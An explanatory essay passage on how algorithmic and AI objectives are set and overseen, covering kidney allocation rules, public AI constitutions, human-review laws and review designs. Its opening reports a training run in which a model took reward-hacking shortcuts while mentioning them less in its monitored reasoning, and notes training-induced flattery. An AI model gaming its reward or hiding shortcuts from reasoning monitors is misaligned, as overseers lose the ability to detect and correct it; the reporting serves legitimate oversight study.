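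The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

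Over the course of training, the model openly discussed shortcuts less often, but features associated with shortcuts became more common in its solutions. Judged only by the open discussion, the training would have looked successful. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but a model could also reduce it by mentioning them less, and training favors whatever reduces the penalty. This can happen without the model intending to deceive.

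In a similar Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the part of the training that gave penalties, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Reading the reasoning was still worthwhile, because even at the end the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts.

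Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. This decision has a drawback, because penalizing a planned shortcut that a reviewer finds in the reasoning would give the reviewer direct influence over the objective. But it would also make the reasoning less reliable for the next reviewer. Developers can instead use the discovery to find and correct the faulty test or reward that encouraged the shortcut. The reviewer's judgment then still changes the objective, without teaching the model to leave things out of its reasoning.

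It is often hard to tell which part of training caused a problem. OpenAI could say only that several changes might have contributed to the flattery, even though it had designed the training itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a particular trait more common. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, tested the method on several kinds of reinforcement learning. If it works on the largest models, developers could check how much a new source of feedback encourages flattery before they release a model trained on it.

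## How has public input changed what an algorithm is for?

ChatGPT users who pressed the thumbs-up button in 2025 helped change a model's objective without knowing it. By contrast, people in the United States deliberately changed the objective of the algorithm that determines who gets the first offer of a donated kidney, through about ten years of hearings, drafts and legal advice. David Robinson, who studies how people govern algorithms, describes the process in *Voices in the Code*. The participants included patients, surgeons, data scientists, public officials and advocates, according to the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation.

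### What the kidney algorithm ranks

In July 2012, 92,696 people in the US were waiting for a kidney or for a kidney and pancreas together. When a kidney becomes available, software lists the eligible patients in order, and a regional organization offers it to the first. If a surgeon declines the offer, the organization moves to the next patient. Like a rejection by the hypothetical benefits officer, the surgeon's refusal changes a single result, in this case who gets the kidney, but not how the software ranks patients for the next one.

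The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which administers the waiting list under a 1984 federal law, writes the ranking rules. OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* explains how waiting time gradually became the main factor in the rankings. Patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's had priority at first, but better anti-rejection drugs made close matches less important, so OPTN reduced that priority.

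The physician John Friedewald, who chaired OPTN's kidney committee in 2013, told OPTN's board that this system did not "accomplish any goal other than transplanting the candidate waiting the longest" (Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*). Some kidneys that could have lasted decades went to people with only a few years to live. Young patients sometimes received kidneys that soon wore out, and then needed another transplant.

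### The proposal to maximize years of life

In 2003, OPTN's board ordered a review, and a year later it asked the reviewers to consider how much longer people would live with a transplant. The reviewers developed a measure called life years from transplant (LYFT), the time a particular patient could expect to gain from a particular kidney. If a kidney would add 15 years to one person's life and five to another's, the first person would rank higher on this measure, even if the second had waited much longer.

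The committee ran more than 50 simulations of possible rules. Friedewald showed the board what five designs would achieve.

| Design | Extra years of life from each year's transplants | Kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
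| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

Age matching gives priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Longevity matching offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of adult patients likely to live longest after a transplant.

The designs that gained the most years of life gave the fewest kidneys to older people. One patient with an inherited kidney disease objected that favoring the young would punish people for looking after themselves. Healthy habits had made this patient's kidneys last longer, so the patient would be older, and lower on the list, when the kidneys failed (Stanford HAI, *Evolution of an Algorithm*, 2020). Hospitals objected that they could not keep every patient's medical tests up to date, because a patient's LYFT score depended on the kidney on offer and the order could change greatly from one offer to the next.

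Public debate helped move the committee away from LYFT. At a public forum in 2009, participants recommended age matching as a simpler alternative. The committee included it in a 2011 draft but dropped it after hearing that it might violate the federal Age Discrimination Act. Friedewald told Kaiser Health News that the objection came from the Department of Justice.

### What the compromise gave up

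OPTN chose longevity matching, and the new rules took effect in late 2014. In the committee's simulations, the rules would gain about a third as many years of life as LYFT without national sharing, but people over 50 would get 52% of the kidneys instead of 29%.

Age still strongly affects who gets priority for the best kidneys. The formula that estimates how long patients will live after a transplant uses their age, time on dialysis, diabetes status and any earlier transplant. When the committee applied it to the waiting list, 97% of patients aged 18 to 25 ranked in the top fifth, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody older. The compromise limited this preference to a fifth of the kidneys and made age one of four factors.

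The objective was largely settled by September 2012, when OPTN invited written comments on the whole plan. Sixteen comments concerned the survival formula, including its accuracy and its use of age, but the committee left it unchanged. Comments had more effect on details. For example, the committee had planned to require special consent from patients for other kinds of kidney too, but limited the requirement to the lowest-quality ones.

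The number of comments is a poor guide to whether the committee should have yielded to objections. The plan also gave patients credit for time spent on dialysis before joining the waiting list. Eight comments opposed this, and a committee member from another OPTN body wanted a cap. The kidney committee refused because it found that a cap would disproportionately harm minority patients. OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee strongly supported the credit, so these patients had organized representation even if few of them wrote in.

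### How one weight reorders two patients

Within each priority group, the software ranks patients by points, including one for each year they have waited. The 2014 change also concerned patients whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys. In 2010, patients incompatible with 97% of donors received about one offer a year, while those with the fewest such antibodies received about 17.

The old rules gave four points to anyone incompatible with at least 80% of donors. The new rules use a sliding scale, which gives 17.3 points to someone incompatible with 97%. Suppose two adults in the same area are both eligible for an average-quality kidney and differ only as follows:

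| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible donors | 97% | 0% |
| Years waiting | 2 | 8 |
| Points under the old rules | 2 + 4 = 6 | 8 |
| Points under the new rules | 2 + 17.3 = 19.3 | 8 |

The old rules put B first and the new ones put A first, though neither patient has changed. The new rules give A's antibodies the same weight as more than 17 years of waiting. This is a judgment about fairness, because medical data can show how rarely A gets an offer but not how many years of B's waiting should offset that. Friedewald reported no opposition to the scale.

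### Lungs, and the unfinished kidney revision

OPTN has since adopted a single Composite Allocation Score for lung patients, with explicit weights for medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant and access for people who are hard to match. Its earlier lung rules were based only on the risk of dying on the waiting list or in the first year after a transplant. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026), a review of the new system, reports that early studies found higher transplant rates.

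Explicit weights make an objective easier to argue about. Someone who thinks urgency counts for too little can propose a higher weight, and analysts can simulate who would gain or lose. But Robinson found that arguments over fairness in the kidney rules drew attention away from the boundaries of the local areas where organs were first offered, although waiting times could be 20 times as long in one area as in another.

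Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued in 2017 because those fixed boundaries meant a lung donated just across the state line could go to a New Jersey resident who needed it less. The organization running the system then replaced the boundaries with circles around each donor's hospital.

OPTN also wanted to rank kidney patients with a single score. It published a concept paper in 2021, and by October 2023 its kidney committee was adjusting the scoring with simulations from MIT, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023). OPTN paused the project in July 2025. The committee's chair said it had been "shelved for now" and acknowledged members' frustration after so much work (OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025)). In February 2026, the agenda of OPTN's executive committee (2026) listed an emergency change to the lung policy among its priorities,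 but not the kidney revision.

### A public constitution for an AI model

Some AI companies write down how their models should behave, and two of them have asked the public about the text. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In the training method it developed, a model compares two answers using a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These comparisons replace some of the human ratings used to train the reward model, so rewriting the principles can change the objective.

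*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's proposed rules and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas they considered irrelevant.

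The researchers then sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. If 86% of each group agreed, it would score 0.74 and get in. A statement with 98% agreement in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.69 and fail, even if the first group were twice as large and the statement therefore had more overall support than the one that got in.

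*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly true, because the scoring prevented a large group from imposing a rule that a smaller one strongly opposed. But the scoring protected only the two groups that the analysis identified, so a minority spread across both could still lose every vote.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do instead of what it should avoid.

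To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The two models did about equally well in language and math, and raters found them similarly helpful but rated the one trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly better on harmlessness. The public constitution also seemed to change how the model handled controversy. When a user asked whether the moon landing was fake, that model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

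This is good evidence that changing the text changed the model, but it doesn't show that the model did what people had asked for, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although much of the disagreement about an objective is over those conflicts. The participants never had to make the kind of choice the kidney committee did when it decided how many years of waiting an antibody problem was worth.

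### What OpenAI's survey changed

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the US. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

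That figure is hard to interpret as public approval of the rules, because OpenAI chose the questions and the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. A person can also agree with one answer without accepting the rule behind it, just as an officer can approve a file without seeing how the software chose it.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed edits, which then went through internal review. One edit OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for a broad audience "regardless of the political topic", including content about a specific politician or party. It still forbids manipulating particular people or demographic groups. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the earlier wording already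 allowed general persuasive content. The edit was therefore mostly a clarification.

The same summary reports that OpenAI did not adopt two requests that were more substantial. Many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to individuals, and many wanted it to produce erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the danger of mass political targeting and put off the second until it had better safeguards. It had a reasonable argument for caution, because participants judged one answer at a time and had no occasion to consider what would happen if the same rule applied to millions of people. But OpenAI did not go back to ask participants whether they agreed with these decisions or with the edits it adopted.

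OpenAI has not published a test of whether those edits changed its models' behavior. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), scored several GPT-5 models against criteria that the participants had written. On average, the models met more than half of a shortened list of these criteria. These scores measure how well the models already fitted the participants' preferences, but *CoVal* did not compare a model before and after the edits.

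Changing the text may also have little immediate effect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind the document and teach behavior that contradicts it. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following the company's rules. The model scored lower on the rule against political manipulation, the section OpenAI edited after its survey.

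### Who kept the final say

The kidney case is the best evidence here that public debate can change an objective, but its conditions are unusual. Federal law treats donated organs as a national resource, and every patient who wants one depends on the same system. The system's committee had no shareholders to answer to when it accepted fewer total years of life gained from transplants in return for a fairer distribution. Even so, participants could only persuade, while OPTN's board made the decision within the limits of federal law.

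Anthropic and OpenAI kept control of both the process and the result. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could not require the company to use their constitution in its products. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, but staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback has also influenced earlier versions, though the company says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules.

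Speed is another difficulty. The kidney rules took 11 years from the first review to their introduction. OpenAI's Spec usually describes how its models should behave within the next three months, so a process as slow as OPTN's would end long after those models had been replaced. Surveys are much faster, but they give people less time to learn about the trade-offs. Robinson had read many documents about the kidney system when a few minutes with an insider changed his view of it.

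A private company may also have more to lose from public input. Patients asked to set the target for naviHealth's length-of-stay forecasts would probably want more time in care, which the insurer would have to pay for. Tenants would probably want RealPage's software to recommend lower rents. The companies could consult these people but would have a financial reason to ignore them. Green's proposal for public approval of algorithms is aimed at governments.

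A company could still borrow part of OPTN's method without giving up the final decision. Friedewald's figures showed the board how many years of life each design would gain and how many kidneys would go to older people. An AI company could publish tests of the rules it rejected alongside those it chose, so that outsiders could judge what its choice gave up. But people first need to see the rules, and in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed public specification for the main models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

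## What do laws that require human review demand of the reviewer?

Public hearings about an algorithm's purpose, like those on the kidney rules, are rare. Lawmakers more often require a person to take part in each decision, or to reconsider it on request. In 2022, Green examined 41 such policies for government algorithms, from data protection laws to the manuals of American risk-assessment tools, and found three approaches.

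Twenty policies restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. A nominal human role can be enough to avoid such a restriction, and officials already made the final decision in many of the most disputed uses, such as criminal sentencing. Another 14 policies stressed the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven required "meaningful" human input. None defined the word precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

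Green first objects that most research gives little reason to expect reviewers to do this well. Judges who could override their tools often did so badly. Explanations of an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

The second criticism is that requiring human review can make a bad tool look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score of the risk of reoffending, as long as they also used their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that may not change any sentences cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no point in using it.

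Human review can also shift blame from the people who put a system into use to the person who reviews its output. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to put the system into use.

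### Approval before use

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm, including its objective, before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves officials' judgment and that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this explanation before the agency could start using the algorithm. If the algorithm ignored something essential to the decision, the agency would have to change or abandon it instead of relying on staff to make up for the gap.

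Part of the case for human review holds despite these criticisms. Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, argues that justice for individuals requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. Studies of accuracy don't test that argument. The claimant who replied late because of a hospital stay needs someone who can take the explanation into account, even if reviewers on average predict less accurately than the software. Green objects to a right to human review after the decision for more practical reasons. Such a review comes after the harm and can be slow, and many people don't know about it or can't afford it.

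Green also accepts that better designs might improve oversight, and mentions the Allegheny County workers who caught their tool's errors. As that case shows, members of the public who approve an algorithm in advance cannot catch a fault that appears later. Green's proposal allows for both public approval and human review, because an agency could keep human reviewers if it had evidence that they helped.

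### When human involvement takes a decision outside the law

Several of the main laws impose their strictest duties only when people play too small a part in the decision. The California and Colorado rules in the table take effect on January 1, 2027. The description of California's rules comes from Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals.

| Law | What takes a decision outside the rule | What applies otherwise |
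|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | The decision is not based "solely" on automated processing | A ban on decisions with significant effects, with exceptions that usually include a right to human intervention |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There is "meaningful human involvement" | Usually permission, with a right to human intervention; stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records |
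| California privacy regulations | A reviewer can interpret the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Notice, and in many cases a choice to opt out or appeal to a person |
| Colorado's 2026 act | The tool did not "materially influence" the decision | Notice, an explanation after a bad outcome, and a right to request human review |

A company can avoid some duties by employing reviewers, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what they do. European courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

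Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. The company said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled the opposite way for several drivers because Uber had not shown that its staff's part was much more than symbolic. The court considered what the reviewers had contributed, not only whether they had taken part.

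In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks use this score when they decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a loan officer make the final decision therefore does not necessarily exempt the company that calculated the score from the rules on automated decisions.

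The UK act addresses a similar concern with a general test. Anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior.

These tests concern whether a person took a real part in a decision, and they set few requirements for what the software should look for. Uber could satisfy Article 22 by having qualified staff investigate each suspected fraud, even if its software kept flagging the same behavior. SCHUFA could keep predicting repayment in the same way if it had a legal basis and provided the required safeguards.

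### Designing for the person in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies mainly to the companies that build high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Having a person make the final decision does not by itself exempt a system from these rules.

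The requirements were due to apply from August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to disregard a system, but not that they do so in any particular case, so they can still agree with a tool that is usually right. But reviewers can have every ability Article 14 lists and still be afraid to use it, like the naviHealth case managers with length-of-stay targets. A European employer that set such a target might have trouble showing that its reviewers had real authority. Unlike RealPage's settlement, however, Article 14 does not explicitly ban rewarding people for agreeing with the system.

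### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, imposes duties on a company when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The tool's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. It is hard to establish from one decision that the output had this effect, because a recruiter who rejects a candidate with a low score may have disliked the same things about the application that lowered the score.

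In August, the Colorado attorney general's office proposed two tests for whether an output counts (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). Under the first, an output would count unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, it would count only if it was a substantial factor. Suppose an automated score makes up 15% of a candidate's total and interviews make up the rest. The score would probably count under the first test, but under the second the employer could argue that it doesn't, because the interviews played a much larger part.

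Under both versions, the state would presume that an output had influenced a decision if the output scored, ranked or classified the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision agreed with it. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence. The presumption also covered outputs used to screen what the decision-maker saw, as when a recruiter carefully reads 20 applications but never sees the 480 that the software ranked lower.

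Businesses objected that a recruiter might independently reach the same conclusion as the software. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred the second test and said the first could cover almost any output that a reviewer happened to agree with. Businesses are right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but it doesn't prove independence either, and the employer is in a much better position than a rejected candidate to know what the recruiter read. If the state wrongly presumes influence, the employer has to give notices and explanations and, where reasonable, offer a review, but it is not presumed to have discriminated against anyone.

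The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted version. An output such as a score or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the company reviews it before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person deciding:

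- independently analyzed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority to conduct that review
- had the relevant expertise

This list resembles the second August test but adds time, which could matter a great deal in hiring. A recruiter who gets through 300 ranked applications in two hours spends an average of 24 seconds on each, and an employer would struggle to call that independent analysis.

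In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies candidates' work samples, interviews them and looks at their AI scores. The state presumes that the scores influenced the decision because the manager saw them, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager simply hires the person at the top of the list, the employer has no such evidence. Either way, the employer needs records. The law firm Seyfarth had warned that both August versions could require organizations to preserve evidence of independent judgment.

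Even good records may not show who shaped the decision. The analysts in the farming cooperative trial could probably have met all four conditions, yet their written reasons seldom mentioned the AI agent that had swayed them. An employer with similar records might rebut the presumption even though its tool had a strong influence. The first August test listed as evidence a judgment recorded before the decision-maker could see the output, which would be harder to produce by accident.

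The adopted list of evidence also includes departing from the tool's output. A departure in a single case may be a good sign that a person thought independently, but departures across many cases are weaker evidence, because someone who always charges a little less than the software recommends is still following it.

### What a rejected applicant can ask for

If a covered tool contributes to a bad outcome, the company must explain the decision and the tool's role within 30 days. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required the company to describe the role of any human reviewers. It required specific reasons, so citing "internal standards" was not enough. For example, a landlord who charged a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have to tell the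 tenant the score and the personal data behind it.

The applicant can then request a human review. Under the act, the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also know the tool's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. These conditions cover all three parts of meaningful oversight that Green found in earlier policies, which did not define meaningful oversight precisely.

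According to Staney, the company has ten days to confirm a request and 45 to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. The second reviewer therefore has less automated help than the first, which may reduce automation bias. But the duty not to default to the output concerns how a reviewer thinks, so it will be hard to check when the reviewer agrees with the software.

The act requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This could seriously limit reviews in hiring, where an employer may have filled the job before the review ends. Applicants can also have wrong personal data corrected, but the act excludes "opinions, predictions, scores" from this right.

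Suppose a hiring tool predicts how long people will stay in a job, and gives low scores to anyone with a gap in employment. An applicant whose record shows a gap by mistake can have the dates corrected. Another applicant, who did take two years off to care for a parent, can ask a person to reconsider the rejection. If the reviewer decides the gap is irrelevant, this applicant may get an interview. The tool can still give the next caregiver the same low score, because the act does not require the employer to reconsider the tool's objective or to pass the reviewer's reasoning to whoever maintains the tool.

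### Duties that could reach the objective

Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act omits the earlier law's impact assessments, risk-management programs and duty of reasonable care. An impact assessment might have led the employer to ask whether length of stay was a good measure of an employee, or whether relying on predictions of it would exclude caregivers. Assessments can become a formality, but they at least direct attention to the tool's design and everyone it affects.

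Some of the remaining duties could indirectly lead to changes in a tool. Developers must tell the companies that use it about its known limitations and give them instructions for monitoring it. In the August draft, those instructions were to include, where appropriate, ways to analyze data from many decisions and to adjust the tool. But receiving the instructions does not oblige a company to follow them.

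Developers must also report important updates, including changes to default settings. A private developer that removed a possible recommendation from a covered tool, as ICE did with "release" in 2017, would have to notify the companies using it. Rejected applicants would not be entitled to notice, but they could ask for the tool's version number. By comparing version numbers and stated reasons, applicants or journalists might work out when a tool had changed and what it had started to penalize. Only the attorney general could sue the company under the act, and the company would first have 60 days to correct the violation.

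The EU's data protection regulation requires an organization planning extensive automated evaluation of people to first assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Some EU countries added their own requirements, and Green notes that Slovenia's included an impact assessment before automated decisions. The AI Act also requires public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. An organization that later has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk must stop using it and inform the provider. Authorities can order corrections or have a system withdrawn from the market.

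An overseer's doubts about individual cases could start this process if somebody collects them and recognizes a risk that the act covers. Even then, the organization makes the first assessment itself and does not need public approval, which Green's proposal would require. A hiring tool could pass every assessment and still predict something that applicants would consider a poor measure of their worth.

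It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce its rules. The attorney general said the office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding and asked for at least 12 months to comply. Staney reports that a court order in a lawsuit by xAI has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The suit began as a challenge to the 2024 law, and the National Law Review considers many of its claims moot because the new act dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the center of the dispute. As of December 3, 2026, the adopted rules were not yet final.

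## Which oversight designs give a reviewer's judgment more effect?

Colorado's rules accept time, authority, expertise and independent analysis as evidence that a person really made a decision. An organization can provide all four and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes or whether anyone acts on what they find. Some designs aim to improve the review of single cases, but changing the objective requires a design that passes reviewers' objections to the people who control the software.

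### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A common remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this technique with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students.

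Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but had edited its advice to get worse with each block of ten recordings. The advice was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the advice before each recording, while the other half classified the recording first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer.

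Accuracy with the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not help overall. In the final block, the group that judged first scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from chance, while the other group scored 65%. That difference is fairly uncertain because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely (a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.09). The trial is therefore stronger evidence that judging first brought no benefit than that it did harm.

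Participants who judged first lost accuracy by changing correct answers to match bad advice. Their ability to classify the recordings on their own did not get significantly worse. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led these participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

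Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of successful oversight: the person and the machine together should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants did worse than the machine when it was 90% accurate. In the later blocks, they did better than the machine but worse than people working unaided.

The trial covered one skill in a laboratory, with no patient to examine and a machine that failed unusually fast. Judging first may also be a drawback when the machine is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians often dismiss correct advice in favor of their first impressions, and writing an impression down could make it harder to give up.

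But first judgments can be useful to an organization even if they don't help the reviewer. Suppose physicians working alone are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. Their first answers would agree with a 90% accurate machine in 74% of cases, a 50% accurate machine in 50%, and a machine that is always wrong in 20%. A hospital that tracked the agreement rate could notice that a machine was failing even if none of its physicians did. Amsterdam learned about the faults in Smart Check from a similar comparison. Judging every case twice is slow, so an office could collect first judgments for a random tenth of its cases.

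### Planting known errors

Staff who screen X-ray images for weapons see few real ones, so their attention can drift. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. Anthropic used the same idea when it planted a dangerous command to measure how carefully people read permission prompts. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) recommends that any executive who relies on human oversight use such tests and set thresholds at which the machine must hand a case to a person.

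Planted errors can help estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss, which an override rate doesn't measure. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate was about 80%. If they also caught 16 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 20 in all, and they missed about four. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If the reviewer catches eight of ten, the range is 49% to 94%, which is too wide to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. The office has to make sure that no planted error takes effect.

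Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that the test's designer thought of and considers mistakes. If a benefits office treats an unanswered letter as an admission of debt, it will not plant a file in which a claimant who owes nothing failed to reply.

### Giving reviewers fewer cases

An officer with 120 hours a month for 200 files has 36 minutes for each. Doubling that time would require a second officer or half as many files. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Neither source shows how many errors a particular caseload limit would prevent. An office could find out by planting errors in files and comparing how many its reviewers catch under different caseloads.

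Some organizations may prefer to send people only the cases in which the model's confidence score is low. The number of cases sent can depend heavily on how the model is configured, even when accuracy barely changes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of the AI model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of the answers under one configuration and 41.0% under another.

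Part of the spread arose because some configurations extracted a score before the model had reached its final answer. But an office could easily make the same mistake, and its managers would see only the length of the review queue.

Reviewers who see only the cases on which several models disagree will also miss those where the models agree with each other but not with human coders. This happened on 191 questions, to which all eight configurations gave the same label. The office therefore also needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases. The EDPS points out that checking a sample after decisions take effect may be too late to prevent harm, and that people outside the sample get no check at all.

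### Turning overrides into evidence

When reviewers record why they override a tool, an organization can look for patterns and test whether the reviewers were right. In credit scoring, for example, lenders call it a low-side override when a loan officer approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override when the officer refuses one who scored above it.

Suppose a bank's officers approve 200 low-scoring applicants in a year and give "recent change of job" as the reason. If 4% of them default, about the same as borrowers just above the cutoff, the score probably underrates people who change jobs, and the bank should correct it. If 15% default, the officers were probably too generous. When officers refuse applicants who scored above the cutoff, the bank gets no such evidence, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. To find out, it would have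 to lend to some of them at random and accept the losses.

An organization can also commit to investigating the tool after a set number of overrides for the same reason, such as 50. Counting overrides by reason is more informative than counting the total, which mixes good and bad overrides. The organization should then test the tool before deciding whether to change it. ICE skipped that test in 2014, when it edited its scoring to fit officers' decisions.

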